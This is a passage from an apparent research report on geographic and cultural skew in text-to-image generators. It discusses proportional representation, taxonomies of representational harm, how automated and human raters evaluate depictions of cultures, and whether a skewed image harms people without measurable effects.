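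Saxena and colleagues say that basing decisions on location alone isn't unlawful in the United States, and they criticise earlier definitions of spatial fairness for measuring only location. They worry that location can stand in for race or national origin. They cite a ProPublica finding that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than drivers with the same risk elsewhere.

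They also argue that the law should treat a home address as something a poor family can't realistically change. That reasoning could support equal service for users wherever they live, but it doesn't apply to the place in the picture, which a user can change by typing another name.

### A single picture can't be proportional

Every reference in the table describes a set of images, but a person who asks for one kitchen gets a single image, which can't be 60% from B and 30% from C. A proportional model can only pick a country at random, using the reference's shares as the odds, and most people will still see a kitchen from a country other than their own.

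Suppose each user in the example wants a kitchen from their own country, and 70% of users live in A, 20% in B and 10% in C. The table shows how many would get one on the first try.

| Model's mix of A/B/C | Users in A | Users in B | Users in C | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (100/0/0) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| The skewed model (80/15/5) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| Matches its users (70/20/10) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 54% |
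| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The most skewed model satisfies the most people. A system that always makes its best guess can turn a majority in its training data into nearly all of its output. Jalal and colleagues trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then had PULSE use it to rebuild blurred photos. PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats.

For this reason they favour random output, which also lets an unhappy user run the system again. But some users need many more tries than others. With the 80/15/5 model, a user in A needs 1.25 tries on average to get a kitchen from their own country, while a user in C needs 20. Showing several pictures at once, as Hutchinson and colleagues proposed, works better, because a set of four that deliberately included all three countries would give every user at least one kitchen from their own.

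### Is an American kitchen a sensible guess?

A defender of the American default could accept all this and still argue that a prompt written in English gives some evidence of place. More native English speakers live in the United States than in any other country, so an American kitchen would be the best single guess.

Jalal and colleagues define a stricter version of proportional representation that applies to each input separately. Under it, the mix of images for "a kitchen" should match the kitchens that people who type those English words have in mind, and the right mix for the same request in Hindi could be different. The language of a prompt is evidence about what the user wants, and it would be strange to ignore it.

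It's weaker evidence than it looks, though. India has more weekly ChatGPT users than the United States, and many Indians write in English. So do many people whose first language isn't English, partly because the tools often work worse in other languages. None of the usage figures above break down English image prompts by country. If Americans wrote 40% of them and no other country came close, an American kitchen would be the best single guess but still wrong for most of the people asking, assuming they wanted a kitchen like their own.

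English speakers outside the United States also get little benefit from the default. Basu and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. When the prompts didn't name a country, Australian and German participants both gave the images an average of 2.26 for resemblance to their surroundings. The average was 2.23 in New Zealand and 2.22 in Estonia. British ratings were somewhat higher but still far below American ones, and only Indian ratings came close to the American level. If the models were inferring location from the prompt's language, Australians should have given higher ratings than Germans.

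Adding "in Australia" to the prompt, the usual suggestion for Australians, may also bring in the kangaroos and outback that Urman and colleagues found after prompt revision, so a wrong guess can take more than one correction to fix. A prompt in English is a good reason to draw more kitchens from English-speaking countries, but not much of a reason to draw nearly all of them from one country.

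## Which kinds of representational harm can a skewed image be?

A representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, or from leaving the group out. Researchers have divided these harms into categories such as stereotyping and erasure, mostly for systems that write text or label photographs. A skewed image can fit several of these categories, but whether it does usually depends on a fact that isn't in the image. Some of the most common skews don't fit any of the categories well.

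### Allocative and representational harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a paper that distinguished allocative harms from representational ones. Crawford used the distinction that December in a keynote at a large machine-learning conference. Gizmodo reported her saying that an allocative harm occurs when a system allocates or withholds an opportunity or resource, as when a bank's software keeps denying mortgages to women. Representational harms reinforce the subordination of some groups "along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource. Google Photos caused one when it labelled Black people as gorillas.

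A representational harm can lead to an allocative one. Crawford cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up ads for criminal background checks. An employer who looked up an applicant might see the ads and hire someone else, which would be an allocative harm. Crawford argued that linking Black people with crime is a problem even outside hiring.

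In her comparison, reproduced in the online guide *bias i*, allocative harms are immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, while representational harms are long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise. This difference may be why fairness research concentrated on loans and jobs for so long. Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that representation now matters more, because generative systems mainly express meaning and don't make decisions about people.

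An image generator could still contribute to an allocative harm. Suppose an insurer trained valuation software on generated pictures of houses, and the software then undervalued real houses in Lagos. Homeowners there would lose money, but nobody could infer that loss from the pictures alone.

Quality-of-service harm falls on the person using the tool. A Somali user who can't get a picture of a Somali breakfast gets worse service. If the system shows another culture's breakfast instead, it may also misrepresent Somalis in general, including those who never use it.

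### The finer categories

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on the harms of algorithms. They found 14 kinds of representational harm and merged them into six, using terms from research on image tagging, in which software attaches words to a photograph. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, give examples from tagging for all six:

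- Stereotyping repeats an over-generalised belief about a group, as when a system tags female doctors as nurses.
- Demeaning suggests that a group deserves less respect. Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" would do this.
- Erasure is a failure to recognise a group, or the objects and activities bound up with its identity. A system might have a tag for the Bible but none for the Quran or the Torah.
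- Alienation ignores the fact that group membership matters to the scene. For example, a photograph of suffragists marching gets only the tags "people", "walking" and "street".
- Reifying treats the boundaries of a group as natural and fixed, as software does when it sorts all faces into two genders.
- Denying self-identification means putting people into a category without their involvement or consent.

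The lists differ slightly. Katzman and colleagues count alienation as a form of erasure and treat denying self-identification as a harm to individuals that can lead to the others.

Image generation reverses the task by turning words into pictures. Denying self-identification mostly doesn't apply, because the people in generated pictures are usually invented. It could still apply to a system that alters a picture of a real person, as PULSE did when it turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Reifying could apply too broadly, because any picture generated for "a Nigerian person" links a nationality to an appearance, whether the picture is good or bad.

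Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that such lists confuse what a system does with the results. They borrow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between saying words, performing an act by saying them, and causing an effect. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the effect may be that another person passes it. Similarly, they treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and the harm as the effect of those acts, which is to further entrench an unjust ranking of social groups.

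The definitions of stereotyping, demeaning and erasure depend on similarity and difference. Stereotyping presents a group's members as like one another and unlike other people, and treats the shared feature as the mark of a genuine member. Demeaning also sets a group apart, and disempowers it, but without defining who is a genuine member. Erasure makes a social hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, for instance by treating two groups as the same.

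Corvi and colleagues wrote these definitions for language and say they would need some adaptation for other media. One obstacle is that a sentence can describe "all Egyptians", while a picture shows one man in a pharaoh's headcloth, so the generalisation has to come from the prompt or from seeing the same headcloth repeatedly. They also count the entrenchment as happening as soon as the system produces the output, though researchers disagree about whether a harm needs a visible effect.

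### What would turn an output into a harm?

The table applies the categories to some typical outputs. The last column lists the facts someone would have to establish before using each label.

| Output | Possible category | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| An American house for "a house" | Erasure | Across many images, the houses of some marginalised group almost never appear |
| A run-down street for "a street in Lagos" | Stereotyping | People widely think of Lagos as run-down, and the images show this more often than it occurs there |
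| The same street | Demeaning | The depiction lowers the standing of the people who live there, whether or not it is accurate |
| Indian dress for a Bangladeshi family | Erasure | The dress is not also common in Bangladesh, and the model makes the substitution regularly |
| A Western dish for a named local dish | Erasure | The dish matters to the group's identity, and the mistakes tend to run in one direction |
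| An ancient headcloth on Egyptians at work, at home and on a flight | Stereotyping | People associate the headcloth with Egyptians, who rarely wear one today |

The run-down street is the hardest to classify. Qadri and colleagues showed their focus groups images generated from the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar". A Pakistani participant described a dusty street with a few rickshaws and said the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork were missing. Peshawar does have dusty streets, so the picture isn't false. Whether it stereotypes the city depends on how common those streets are.

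The street can be demeaning even if it is accurate. Engelmann and Susser argue that accurate depictions can help keep a group in a low position. This might happen if a model drew the slums of Lagos faithfully but left poverty out of its European cities.

Qadri and colleagues report a much clearer case than dress of one country's culture being given to another. Prompts for Bangladesh's Language Day produced images with Hindi text. The day commemorates protesters killed in 1952 in a campaign for official recognition of Bengali, so the images replaced the very language the day honors. This fits Engelmann and Susser's description of erasure, where a group receives the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. It also fits alienation, because removing the Bengali script also removes the history behind the day.

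*Going PLACES* (2026) treats replacing local concepts with their nearest Western equivalents as a kind of erasure. In *Back to the Communities*, participants reported that a model drew canjeero, a Somali flatbread, as chapati or Ethiopian injera. Neither is Western, and the three look alike, so this could be a plain error. One way to tell error from erasure would be to check whether a model also makes the reverse mistake. If it draws canjeero as pancakes but never draws pancakes as canjeero, similarity alone can't explain the mistake.

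The example of the Egyptian headcloth comes from *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, by Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025). They use a further category, exoticism, for images that exaggerate certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy, and keep doing so when the prompt adds other details. Exoticism is close to what this report calls flattening.

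To measure how much naming an activity changed the images, researchers made 25 Stable Diffusion images for each prompt, such as "person from Egypt cooking", and compared them with images for "person from Egypt". A similarity score near 1 means that adding the activity changed the images little. The average was 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Latin America, with Papua New Guinea highest at 0.88. The average for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia was 0.40. The score covers the whole image, so a repeated background or pose would raise it, as would repeated clothing. The evidence specifically about clothing comes from the researchers' own inspection of the images.

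Viewers may not share a researcher's idea of a category. Rege and colleagues asked people to rate images of their own culture separately for offensiveness and stereotyping. People in a pilot disagreed so much about what "stereotypical" meant that the researchers added examples to that question, but they left "offensive" to each person's judgment.

### How many pictures does erasure take?

A person can find a single image demeaning, but erasure has to be judged across many images, since one picture of an American house doesn't erase other groups. Suppose a group's houses ought to make up 5% of the results. Even a model that met this target exactly would leave them out of 81% of sets of four images, but only 0.6% of sets of 100. Their absence from a set of 100 would therefore be good evidence that the model underrepresents them.

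The taxonomies don't handle skewed distributions well. Corvi and colleagues say that their framework covers particular behaviours, not distributions. Shelby and colleagues define erasure as systematic absence or under-representation, which does cover a distribution. But under-representation has to be judged against a reference mix of places, and people disagree about which mix is fair. The row for the American house therefore uses the words "almost never", because near-total absence counts as under-representation against most references.

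The way researchers measure a skew doesn't determine which kind of harm it is. Katzman and colleagues sorted the ways of measuring unfairness in image tagging into five families, such as comparing distributions and comparing accuracy. They found that researchers could use each family to study stereotyping, demeaning, erasure or reifying. In their example of erasure, which comes from comparing distributions, a system tags dishes from rich countries by name and dishes from poorer ones as "food". Someone could also read those tags as demeaning. Katzman and colleagues recommend that researchers state which harm they mean, because readers can't work it out from the method.

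### Rooms, roads and forests

Most representational harms are harms to social groups, and an object such as a chair doesn't belong to one. Katzman and colleagues partly solve this problem by including objects tied to a group's identity, such as a menorah. That covers jollof rice and wedding clothes, but it doesn't obviously cover a stove, a car or the forests that Liu and colleagues requested from DALL·E 2. The kind of tree in a generated forest has nothing to do with most people's identity, but it might for a community whose life and beliefs centre on a rainforest. Because this depends on the people, researchers can't determine it by analysing the image alone.

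Scenes that show poverty but no people are a more serious difficulty. *GeoDiv* found dirt roads in images of Nigeria, and these can look poor even with nobody on them. *Going PLACES* counts this kind of depiction as demeaning, which seems reasonable because viewers probably draw conclusions about people from the state of their streets. But the argument then depends on viewers making an inference from the road to the residents, which isn't needed when the picture shows a person.

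### Flattening without subordination

Urman and colleagues found the highest flattening scores for Swiss and Nordic contexts, with their snow and chalets, but people there are probably among those whom flattening harms least. This flattening would hardly count as a harm under the definitions of Katzman and colleagues and Corvi and colleagues, because both definitions require an unjust social hierarchy and the Swiss aren't near the bottom of one.

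Corvi and colleagues allow for flattering stereotypes, so the chalets could count as a harm if they made Switzerland look superior to places that the same model draws as slums. The harm would then fall on people in those other places.

Engelmann and Susser, drawing on the political theorist Nancy Fraser, ask instead whether a depiction makes it harder for people to take part in society as equals. This test explains why a chalet matters less than a headcloth, and it doesn't require finding a correct picture of Switzerland. But it is much harder to apply, because the answer depends on how others treat the Swiss or the Egyptians, which can't be learned from a set of images.

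Skewed images can also harm groups within a favoured country. Ghosh and colleagues found that adding the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans or Australians produced traditional headgear and ornaments in every activity. Prompts for Indigenous Americans wearing caps still produced feathered headgear, although the same prompts for Americans produced caps. An average score for the whole United States would hide this difference.

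### Adding signs of a culture

Making a missing group visible can replace erasure with stereotyping. A developer who worries that generated kitchens never look Egyptian could have the system add something Egyptian, which a picture has to show through objects. The result could easily resemble the prompts that Urman and colleagues collected, where the rewriting step added pyramids and hieroglyphs.

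Katzman and colleagues describe the same conflict in tagging. Removing tags for social groups stops software from enforcing the boundaries between them, but it can also erase the groups. Giving Black and white football players the same distribution of tags might remove a stereotype, but it might also deny that race has affected the players' lives. A rule against headscarves in images of Pakistan would similarly erase the women who wear them. Qadri and colleagues' participants objected to seeing headscarves in every picture of Muslim women, but not to seeing them in a picture of Eid.

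Crawford also asked whose idea of neutral developers would use when they remove offensive associations from a system to make it neutral. For example, a kitchen with every sign of place removed might still look American to people in other countries.

Katzman and colleagues suggest that the answer should depend on how a system is used. They would accept removing some tags on a social media platform but might keep them in a tool that describes photographs to blind people, for whom a missing description could be worse than a wrong one. Similarly, someone illustrating a book about Egyptian festivals may want more cultural signs than someone who needs a picture of an accountant in Cairo.

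### Almost everyone is outside the default

Harm categories name a group, such as women, Muslims or Dalits (the people at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy), but a regional default can disadvantage nearly everybody. In the survey by Basu and colleagues, residents of all but two countries gave low ratings to images from prompts that didn't name a place. They also compared the "Rich West" with the other countries and found no statistically significant difference, though the sample included few poor countries.

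People who don't live in the United States are not a social group in the sense that these taxonomies use. They include both Finns and Rohingya, and a model that draws an American house when asked for "a house" leaves out both. For a Finn this is probably an inconvenience, which quality-of-service harm describes well. A Rohingya man from Myanmar who took part in *Back to the Communities* said he had tried almost every AI platform and still got faces unlike those of his people. His prompts had named the culture, which is the usual remedy. Erasure describes his case much better, and it depends on his group's position as well as on the pictures.

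To call a default a representational harm, an evaluator would have to look separately at the groups it leaves out. The evaluator would look for groups that can't get an adequate picture by naming themselves in the prompt and that already have low standing elsewhere.

### Harmful to whom, and why?

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined 146 papers on bias in software that processes language. Many did not explain what system behaviour is harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Of the 146, 16% gave a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern and often cited the system's performance instead. Thirty papers gave allocative harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers justified studying a stereotype by citing a distant effect, such as one on hiring, when they could have called the stereotype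 itself harmful.

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers explain their ethical reasoning, draw on work about social hierarchies from outside computer science, and find out how affected people experience the systems. Their survey covered only text, but the recommendations also suit studies of images.

| Study | Who is worse off | In what way, and why | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
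| Basu and colleagues | Residents of under-represented places | The systems are unpleasant to use, add to the dominance of a few countries and spread bias through datasets | Ratings of how well images resemble people's surroundings |
| Ghosh and colleagues | People in 13 countries, and Indigenous people in the United States and Australia | The images present them as exotic, which continues a colonial view of them | Similarity of images across activities, and the researchers' reading of the images |
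| Qadri and colleagues | Bangladeshis, Pakistanis, Dalits and others | Other people confuse or misjudge them, and the images repeat the habits of Western and regional media | Reactions and experiences of 36 participants |
| *Back to the Communities* | Members of the cultures that the models misrepresent | The harms follow the categories of Shelby and colleagues, including stereotyping and erasure | Scores and discussion by members of those cultures |

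Basu and colleagues only partly meet the standard. They say who is affected, but they discuss the harm in a few sentences and call the effect on datasets allocational without saying what anyone would lose. Blodgett and colleagues criticise this habit, though the survey's results on resemblance don't depend on it.

Ghosh and colleagues answer all four questions. Their reasons come from Edward Said's work on Orientalism, a Western way of depicting the East as strange and inferior. The connection between those reasons and the measurement is weak, because a similarity of 0.74 can't show that anyone sees Egyptians as exotic.

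Qadri and colleagues come closest to meeting the standard. A Bangladeshi participant described always being mistaken for Indian while growing up, which explains why Indian details in a picture of Bangladesh could matter. But these experiences came from life and other media, so they are stronger evidence of why participants feared harm from image generators than of harm that has already happened.

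Urman and colleagues present their markedness score as descriptive, so these questions apply to it only if someone later cites it as a measure of harm.

*Back to the Communities* cites Blodgett and colleagues and names the types of harm it refers to, but its participants didn't all agree on what was harmful. Most saw a problem when the prompt "standard breakfast" produced bacon and eggs. Some thought a vague prompt needs some default, provided it isn't always a Western one.

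## Who can judge whether a place or culture is depicted badly?

Members of a culture are usually the best judges of what is wrong with a picture of it. But asking them takes time, and they may disagree, as the argument over bacon and eggs showed, so many evaluations use software or paid online raters instead. Software agrees only weakly with people about culture, and raters from elsewhere often accept stereotypes that residents reject. When evaluations do ask members of the culture, it matters who takes part and how researchers report their disagreements.

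### How well software agrees with people

For *CuRe*, Rege and colleagues compared automatic scores with the answers of raters on Prolific, a paid-survey website. They hired three people per country and showed them generated images of cultural items from that country. The raters judged how similar each image was to four real photographs of the item. They also judged how likely someone would be to find such an image in their country, and the researchers used this as their measure of cultural representativeness.

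Rank correlations between the automatic scores and the raters' answers peaked at about 0.5 for similarity to the photographs but at only 0.28 for cultural representativeness. One method used in earlier work measures how well an image fits the sentence "This image is culturally relevant to", followed by the country's name. Its correlations with representativeness were between 0.05 and 0.13. Using the item's name instead gave 0.18 to 0.24, so the software seems to recognise objects better than countries.

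Part of the gap between the raters' scores and the software's may come from the question the raters were asked. A plain dumpling could easily be found in Ghana without looking anything like banku, so a rater could score the picture highly while software that checks for banku scored it low.

Rege and colleagues also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, to rate the images and give reasons. Its ratings did about as well as the other scores, but its reasons included made-up cultural details, especially for countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Iran. It also described a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, as accurate to Chinese culture.

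A model's general popularity is also a poor guide to how well it depicts a culture. On Image Arena, a website where people choose between two generated images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be expected to beat the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. But the *CuRe* raters gave the newer model 2.99 out of 5 for cultural representativeness and the older one 2.72.

Whether a correlation of 0.28 is low depends partly on how well people agree with one another. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement for 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries. Three raters from the relevant country judged each image. Many of the prompts leave out things that local people would expect to see. A prompt about a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, for example, doesn't mention the priest or the sacred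 fire.

In 44% of ratings, raters gave images less than full marks for matching the prompt. About half of those ratings concerned only things the prompt had stated, 31% concerned only unstated expectations, and 18% concerned both. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about unstated expectations, which a score based only on the prompt's words would miss.

| Study | What people rated | Judge compared with them | Correlation |
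|---|---|---|---|
| Rege and colleagues | Similarity to real photographs | Best automatic score | about 0.5 |
| Rege and colleagues | Cultural representativeness | Best automatic score | 0.28 |
| Nayak and colleagues | Match with the prompt | Best automatic score | 0.31 |
| Nayak and colleagues | Match with the prompt | Other raters | 0.38 |
| Nayak and colleagues | Overall | Best automatic score | 0.31 |
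| Nayak and colleagues | Overall | Other raters | 0.42 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 would mean that software and people ranked a random pair of images the same way about 60% of the time. Two raters, with a correlation of 0.38, would agree about 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The best software therefore comes fairly close to the level of agreement among raters, but that level is low.

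The software's explanations are a bigger problem than its scores. VIEScore, whose scores correlated best with overall ratings, uses a language model to explain each score. Nayak and colleagues had four language models, including the one VIEScore used, compare these explanations with the raters' complaints. The average match was 2.19 out of 5, and giving VIEScore the raters' own instructions raised it only to 2.37. A developer who relied on the explanations could easily fix the wrong problem.

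Overall scores are also a weak measure of stereotyping, even when people give them. The raters' overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how well the image matched the prompt, but only −0.21 with whether they had flagged a stereotype. An image that followed the prompt could get a good overall score despite containing a stereotype. The raters also saw only one image per model for each prompt, which makes a repeated feature hard to notice.

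### Raters inside and outside a region

Where raters live affects their answers. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The images were real photographs from GeoDE and outputs from two models, and they showed six kinds of object, including bags, cars and cooking pots. One person in each region judged each item.

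In one task, raters marked the regions where they would expect to find a similar object or background. Residents recognised real photographs of their region more often than outsiders did, partly because outsiders tended to overlook ordinary things, such as a bag without a regional pattern. The results for generated images were more mixed. Outsiders were often more willing to accept stereotypes, such as rudimentary buildings for Africa, very simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, and meat and potatoes for Europe.

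A follow-up survey helps explain this. One rater in Southeast Asia looked for places that were "classy or elegant" when judging whether a background was European. Some raters searched Google for pictures, so their answers may partly reflect the same web images that models learn from.

In another task, raters compared two images with a third. They agreed more on which of the two showed an object like the one in the third image than on which was more appealing. When judging appeal, some chose the more realistic picture, while others preferred bright colours, luxurious objects or an exaggerated background. A model tuned to please the second group could become more stereotyped as its appeal score rose.

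CLIP, the caption-matching model, had a similar weakness to the outsiders. Its score for how well an image fitted a region was up to 5 points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often stereotyped, than for images of Europe or for real photographs. CLIP was much better at the simpler job of detecting whether the requested object was in the picture. A score above a certain threshold reliably showed that it was, wherever the rater lived.

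Hall and colleagues recommend using raters from both inside and outside a region, because the comparison can expose stereotypes. If outsiders find a picture typical of Africa and Africans don't, it probably shows a stereotype.

The regions were very large, however, and each had only 15 to 25 raters. An "insider" for Africa could be judging a country they had never visited. Even residents sometimes disagreed about whether a real photograph from their own region showed a cooking pot. Because only one rater per region judged each image, a disagreement about a single image could also reflect the individual rather than the region, so patterns across thousands of images are better evidence.

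*CulturalFrames* gives newer evidence of disagreement within countries. Its raters had to be nationals who were born in the country and had spent most of their childhood there, but they still agreed only modestly on how well images matched the prompt. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Age accounted for some of the disagreement. Raters aged 45 or over gave images an average score of 0.68 out of 1 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24. When Nayak and colleagues split the ratings at random, the groups differed by only about 0.01. Women gave higher scores than men in Chile (0.80 and 0.68) but lower scores in China (0.60 and 0.70). The figures for single countries are less reliable because Chile had only 35 raters and China 40.

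### What members of a culture notice

Paid raters answer the researchers' questions, but in their 2023 study of South Asia, Qadri and colleagues let participants help decide what to test. Fifteen people from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh each attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. Between the sessions, they suggested prompts and subjects, which the researchers developed into 120 prompts for four models. In the second session, the participants discussed what was right and wrong in the resulting images.

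They identified three kinds of failure. Models fell back on the look of a dominant culture, repeated familiar tropes, or failed to recognise the subject. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story from rural Punjab, the images left out the heroine, Heer, and showed a man who looked like a North Indian monarch, although Ranjha came from a farming family. A rater who didn't know the story might have scored them highly as handsome portraits.

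Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue that most tests are too thin to detect such failures. They take the distinction between thin and thick from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink would be that somebody closed one eye, while a thick description would explain what the wink meant to the people involved.

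They worked with 37 participants in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who first commented alone on images made from their own prompts and then met in four-hour workshops. The researchers grouped the comments under five headings:

- Incorrectness: the models couldn't draw the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka.
- Missingness: pictures of Sri Lanka never included beaches, post offices or railway stations.
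- Specificity: a participant expected a Marathi sari, but the sari in the picture looked North Indian.
- Coherence: women wore jewellery at a press club in Pakistan, where they would normally go to protest.
- Connotation: every Pakistani man had a beard, which reminded participants of a Western stereotype.

Almost anyone with a photograph of the Lotus Tower could check the first. The jewellery is much harder to check, because every object in the picture can be correct while the scene makes no sense to someone who knows the place.

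*Back to the Communities* began as a plan to turn a long list of cultural elements into a benchmark. The researchers dropped the plan after three online workshops with 34 people from a wide range of countries. Participants accepted that a test could count some things, such as whether an element was present. But experts in cultural studies warned against a universal test, and several participants found images "off" without being able to say why.

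When a model produces a picture of bacon and eggs for the prompt "standard breakfast", anyone scoring the picture first has to decide whether a Western default is wrong. The participants disagreed about that.

Scores can still be useful despite these doubts. In the last stage of the study, groups from eight countries rated 312 images from Google's Gemini app for coherence, stereotypes, demeaning content, satisfaction and emotional response, and then discussed them. The discussion sometimes changed what a score seemed to mean. Irish participants reported fairly positive feelings about pictures of families but complained that many contained alcohol. The group had laughed about it, which may explain the positive ratings. The ratings accurately reflected the group's mood, but it would have been a mistake to read them as approval of the pictures.

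### Communities are divided

The groups also used different standards. Swiss participants found every image of Switzerland stereotypical and none demeaning, because the images resembled the idealised country that Switzerland advertises to tourists. Ugandan participants called 60% of the images of Uganda demeaning. One worried that such pictures would put tourists off, and another objected to seeing grass-thatched huts depicted in 2025.

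People from the same country disagreed as well:

| Country | What the images showed | Who objected | Who objected less or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | A person in Nigeria | The group's only woman, who was also the only one living there | Two men |
| Switzerland | Bavarian lederhosen | A German-speaking Swiss | French-speaking Swiss |
| South Korea | A face with double eyelids | The youngest participant | Two people aged 57 |
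| Ireland | People drinking Guinness | Irish people living abroad | Irish residents |

Each group had only three or four people, so it's hard to know what caused these differences. The Nigerian woman might have objected because of her gender, because she lived in Nigeria, or for some personal reason. The Pakistani and Irish groups agreed most, and both consisted of women of similar ages. High agreement can therefore result from choosing similar people, and it doesn't show that the group's answer is right.

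Recruitment limits the larger studies too. The 2023 focus groups were in English, and 17 of the 36 participants were academic researchers. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the group probably leaned towards urban and upper-class South Asians, which could affect what participants noticed. A Dalit academic pointed out that images of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed an upper-caste celebration. Other participants didn't identify the tropes about Dalits in the same way. Similarly, the Indian groups said less about India standing in for all of South Asia than the Pakistani and Bangladeshi groups did.

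National samples from Prolific probably have a similar slant, since raters need internet access and time for online work. A rater in Lagos may know little about a village in northern Nigeria. In the 2025 workshop in Pakistan, one participant said they had never heard of the festival of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi, while others described how they celebrated it elsewhere in the country.

People who live abroad may also judge differently from residents. The Irish participants abroad connected the Guinness to small insults they had experienced there. They may know less about present-day Ireland, but they know more about how foreigners treat Irish people. An evaluator should ask residents whether a street looks like Dublin, but include Irish people living elsewhere when studying how a stereotype affects them.

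Some studies combine residents with people living abroad. *CulturalFrames* required its raters to live in the country they judged but relaxed the rule for China to find enough people. In *Back to the Communities*, a member of the research team, which was based at British universities, led each group and recruited its other members by convenience. The results would be easier to interpret if such studies reported the two groups' scores separately.

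The weaknesses of community judgement are a reason to involve more kinds of insider, but they don't make outsiders better judges. Participants in the 2025 workshops thought outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate pictures, and one Pakistani participant expected to be just as biased about Africa.

### How to report disagreement

Evaluators often use three raters per image, but three can easily miss a fault that only a minority would recognise. The figures in the table apply when an evaluator picks raters at random from a large group.

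| Share of the group who would notice the fault | Nobody on a panel of 3 notices | At least 2 of 3 notice | Nobody on a panel of 25 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 3% | 7% |
| 30% | 34% | 22% | less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 6% | 65% | almost never |

If one person in ten would recognise the fault, a majority vote of three people would catch it only 3% of the time. A larger panel will probably include someone who notices, but the others would still outvote them. Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes for this reason.

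The right way to report a disagreement depends on what it is about. Sometimes raters see the same fault but differ over how serious it is. Two Chinese raters in *CulturalFrames* both said that the porridge in an image wasn't the kind eaten at the Laba festival, but one scored the image 0 and the other 0.5. Clearer instructions would probably bring their scores closer together, and averaging the scores loses little information.

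In other cases, raters notice different faults in the same image. In a picture of a Brazilian family sharing fish on Good Friday, one rater thought the fish looked raw and another thought the people looked Asian. Both could be right, so the evaluator should list both faults.

Some disagreements, such as the one over the lederhosen, come from a gap in knowledge, and discussion can often settle them. The 2025 workshops had participants judge images alone before they met, which is sensible because people may give way to a confident speaker. Reporting the scores from before and after the discussion would show how many people changed their minds.

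Discussion is less likely to settle what a picture should show. In Pakistan, participants debated whether images of their cities should include electricity poles and stray cats. One said that ambassadors would want a whitewashed version, but that the group wanted the cats. Participants also disagreed about whether pictures of Pakistani women should include some in Western clothes. An evaluator can report how many people took each side and why, but averaging the two positions would produce a view that no participant held.

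A useful report would give the full spread of raters' scores, the reasons behind them and how the researchers recruited the raters. *Back to the Communities* recommends describing raters' ages and cultural backgrounds, and its results suggest adding where they live now. Hall and colleagues recommend telling raters whether to use their own judgement or a fixed definition, and readers need to know which instruction the raters received. When groups of raters differ, researchers can check, as *CulturalFrames* does, whether the gap is larger than one between randomly chosen groups.

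With very small panels, describing the people is better than calculating percentages. By majority vote, the picture of a person in Nigeria would be recorded as "not demeaning". A fuller entry would include that two men saw no problem, while the only woman, who was also the only one living in Nigeria, found the picture demeaning. This wouldn't settle who was right, but the next evaluator would know to ask more women and more people who live in Nigeria.

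## What shows that skewed images harm people?

Experiments have shown that pictures can change what viewers believe about a group of people, at least briefly. Most of these experiments concern gender or race, so the claim that skewed pictures of places have the same effect rests largely on analogy and on users' accounts of their own experience. This lack of direct evidence matters less if an image can count as a harm without affecting anyone.

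### Does a harm need an effect?

A Nigerian woman in *Back to the Communities* found a generated picture demeaning, but two men in her group didn't. The picture could be demeaning even if it never changed anyone's mind or caused her any loss. An article on hateful AI-generated images from the Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics centre, similarly argues that representing an ethnic group as dangerous or depraved is wrong because it deeply disrespects the group's members.

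The best argument for this view is that whether a picture wrongs people shouldn't depend on whether viewers believe it. Suppose someone publishes a picture of an ethnic group as thieves and no viewer is fooled. The group still has a complaint, and it would be strange if that complaint were weaker because the viewers were smart. A rule that demanded proof of damage would also leave the people in the picture to prove it, and they rarely have the means to trace how a stereotype spreads.

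The argument works better for deliberate insults than for defaults. In the Prindle Institute's example, an account posted a hateful picture and made money from the attention. Nobody at an AI company chose an American house to insult Finns. A company that knew its model drew every Nigerian street as a slum and released it anyway might well be showing disrespect, but the evidence would be what the company knew, not the pictures themselves.

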